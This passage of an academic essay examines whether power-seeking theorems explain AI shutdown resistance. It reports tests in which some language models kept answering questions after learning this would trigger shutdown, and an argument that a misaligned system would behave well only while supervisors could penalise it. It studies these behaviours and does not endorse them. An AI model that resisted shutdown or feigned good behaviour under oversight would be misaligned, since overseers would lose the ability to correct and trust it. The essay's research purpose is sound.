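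Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with two unattractive choices. If they accept the result, they also accept that the danger has an easy remedy. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would treat all the sleepy states alike, they give up their reason for expecting it to avoid shutdown, which was that shutdown is only one state.

The second reply is more plausible, but its defenders must say which differences between states would matter for a real goal. Someone who wants to see the garden may care about the difference between roses and tulips but not between two ways of being asleep. Assuming such a goal would justify counting more outcomes outside Dreamland than inside it, but the theorem was supposed to work without assumptions about the agent's goals.

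Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn little about any particular agent from permuted values. He values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her. One could swap these values, but he denies that he could easily have had them the other way round. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible actions greatly increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

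Thorstad's comparison works because we already know a lot about how people usually turn out. How AI systems usually turn out is the point in dispute. He offers some evidence that language models understand morality. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. But a good answer in conversation is weak evidence about what a system will do when it has a difficult task and many ways to complete it.

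### What follows from random goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the disputed premise that an agent's desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and asks what would follow. Gallow also assumes that the agent may care about how things happen as well as how they end. For example, an agent that loves calculating digits of π might not want to interrupt its work to take over the world.

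In a single decision, such an agent is as likely to prefer any one option to any other as the reverse. Gallow finds just three biases:

- towards actions that leave less to chance;
- towards keeping its present desires, at least in many simple decisions;
- towards actions that allow more choices later.

The third bias is close to what Turner and colleagues proved, but it isn't a bias towards survival. In one of Gallow's cases, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. With at most three rounds, the agent has four plans: take the safe option at once, or stop after one, two or three rounds. If each plan is equally likely, the agent has a 75% chance of beginning by pulling the trigger.

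This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events can make its symmetry condition hard to satisfy. But it shows that keeping options open and staying in operation do not always go together. Gallow also points out that one outcome can be more likely than another without being likely. If you ask people for a number between one and a billion, they will choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone will choose either.

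*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth, but points out that in many situations an agent's options can't be usefully ranked by power, so the thesis doesn't predict what the agent will do. The thesis is more likely to be predictive when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. On this view, few of today's tests would be well suited to detecting convergence on power-seeking.

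### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for training in the theorem. They take an agent's possible goals to be the reward functions for which its behaviour in training is optimal. Permuting the rewards of states that the agent never visited in training leaves that behaviour optimal, so the counting argument applies to those states.

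Suppose a robot trained in one building starts work in another, where it can shut down or settle in any of nine rooms. For every goal that fits its training and favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for each room gives nine goals that also fit but favour staying on. If n suitable outcomes are available, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training avoid shutdown, so here at least 90% do.

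This answers the objection that training rules out most goals. It may rule out a vast number and still leave the choice in the new building open. But the result has some important premises of its own:

- The agent learns a goal, and every goal that fits its training is equally likely.
- The agent is patient, and there are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent can't reach any of its training states from the new situation.

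The ban on negative rewards matters because, in this model, the agent collects the reward for shutting down only once but can collect the reward for a room again and again. If every state's reward were negative instead, a sufficiently patient agent would do best to shut down under every permutation, since that would stop the negative rewards from accumulating.

The premise that every fitting goal is equally likely matters most for whether the theorem explains anything. It assumes that what the agent learned in training is no guide to what it will value elsewhere, and the addition example gives a reason to doubt that. Krakovna and Kramar use the example of CoinRun, a game in which agents were trained on levels with a coin at the far end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. So good behaviour in training can leave open which goal the agent has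 learned. But if every fitting goal were equally likely, one would expect the agent to head for an arbitrary spot, and it still ran to the end of the level, as it had in training.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about danger without assuming that goals are drawn uniformly. It argues that a capable system with the wrong goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. The system would therefore earn high rewards, and training would reinforce the wrong goals behind its good behaviour. The theorems count the goals that favour power-seeking, whereas this argument proposes a cause that researchers can test for in actual training. If that cause operates there, it would explain power-seeking even if the uniform premise were false.

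### Models that resisted shutdown

In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported tests in which some leading language models resisted shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which models answering a series of questions learned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. They concluded that certain leading models may resist shutdown under some conditions, and that developers may find this behaviour hard to remove.

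*Revisiting the shutdown problem* is more cautious, arguing that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also questions whether the tests are strong evidence of resistance when both the request to shut down and the reasons for it are clear. Resistance in some test situations is also very different from resistance when a system's actions would lead to catastrophe.

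Taken literally, the uniform premise fits these results badly. If nine outcomes were open to a model that stayed on, and each model's goal were an independent random draw, about eleven of twelve models would resist. A defender can reply that the tests don't meet the theorem's other premises. The models may not plan far ahead or have stable goals, and their makers trained them in similar ways, so their goals aren't independent draws. If so, the results don't count against the theorem, but the theorem also doesn't explain the resistance researchers observed.

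Resistance to shutdown may have a more ordinary explanation. Someone who asks a model to work through a set of questions and then mentions a shutdown may have given it two conflicting instructions. The dispute is partly about whether the model stops resisting when it is told which instruction takes priority. Adding a sentence that tells it this is close to an intervention in Woodward's sense. The sentence doesn't change the number of outcomes available after shutdown or after staying on, so if resistance stopped, the difference-maker would be the unclear instructions rather than the number of options.

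The test has to exclude other effects of the added sentence. Moon's experiments on abstention showed how easily researchers can credit a rule with an effect that comes from the wording around it. A useful comparison would add a sentence of similar length that gives priority to the questions instead. If both sentences reduced resistance equally, the stated priority couldn't be the reason.

If resistance continued under clear instructions, that wouldn't confirm the theorem either. Training may have rewarded the model so often for finishing tasks that it carries on out of habit. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the options as well as the instructions:

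| Change | If the number of options explains resistance | If unclear instructions explain it | If a habit of finishing tasks explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State clearly that shutdown takes priority | Little change | Much less resistance | Perhaps little change |
| Offer more outcomes to a model that stays on | More resistance | Little change | Little change |
| Let the model finish its task before the shutdown | Little change, if other options remain | Less resistance | Much less resistance |

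However, an instruction may change the model's goal. Retargetability doesn't have to involve the reward function, and one could treat the prompt as the input that redirects the model. A clear instruction would then work by giving the model a goal that favours shutdown. The mathematics would still apply, but "most" would now refer to permutations of prompts. How often the model resists would depend on the prompts people write, which are nothing like a random selection.

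### Making the premise testable

The premise about typical goals is hard to test for large language models because each company trains only a few of them, and nobody can observe their goals directly. Researchers could start with small systems, training several hundred agents by the same method from different random starting parameters, and then putting each one in an unfamiliar environment with a shutdown option and n alternatives. If the agents meet the other premises and each learns a random goal that fits its training, the share that stay on should be at least 50% when n is 1, 75% when n is 3 and 90% when n is 9. If the share falls well below these figures, the uniform premise is wrong for that method.

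If a high share of agents avoided shutdown, researchers would need to check why, since the agents might stay on because training always rewarded movement, for example. To test whether the number of outcomes matters, they could divide shutdown into many harmless states, as in Dreamland, and see whether more agents choose it. They could also include shutdown in some agents' training and test whether those agents accept it in new environments. Krakovna and Kramar's proof doesn't cover agents that have already visited the shutdown state, because swapping its reward could change what counts as good behaviour in training.

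Researchers first need to establish whether large models have stable goals at all. Gallow calls for empirical work on this question and on which desires future systems are likely to have. If a model has a goal in the theorem's sense, its choices between the same outcomes should stay much the same when researchers reword the task, and they should change when researchers change the outcomes. Researchers could also look for evidence inside the network. Krakovna and Kramar take a goal to be a set of internal representations of favoured and disfavoured outcomes. If researchers could find such representations, they could alter one and see whether the model's choices changed as predicted. They could then compare the goals of many separately trained models to estimate how often training produces each kind, and use those frequencies in place of the equal weights.
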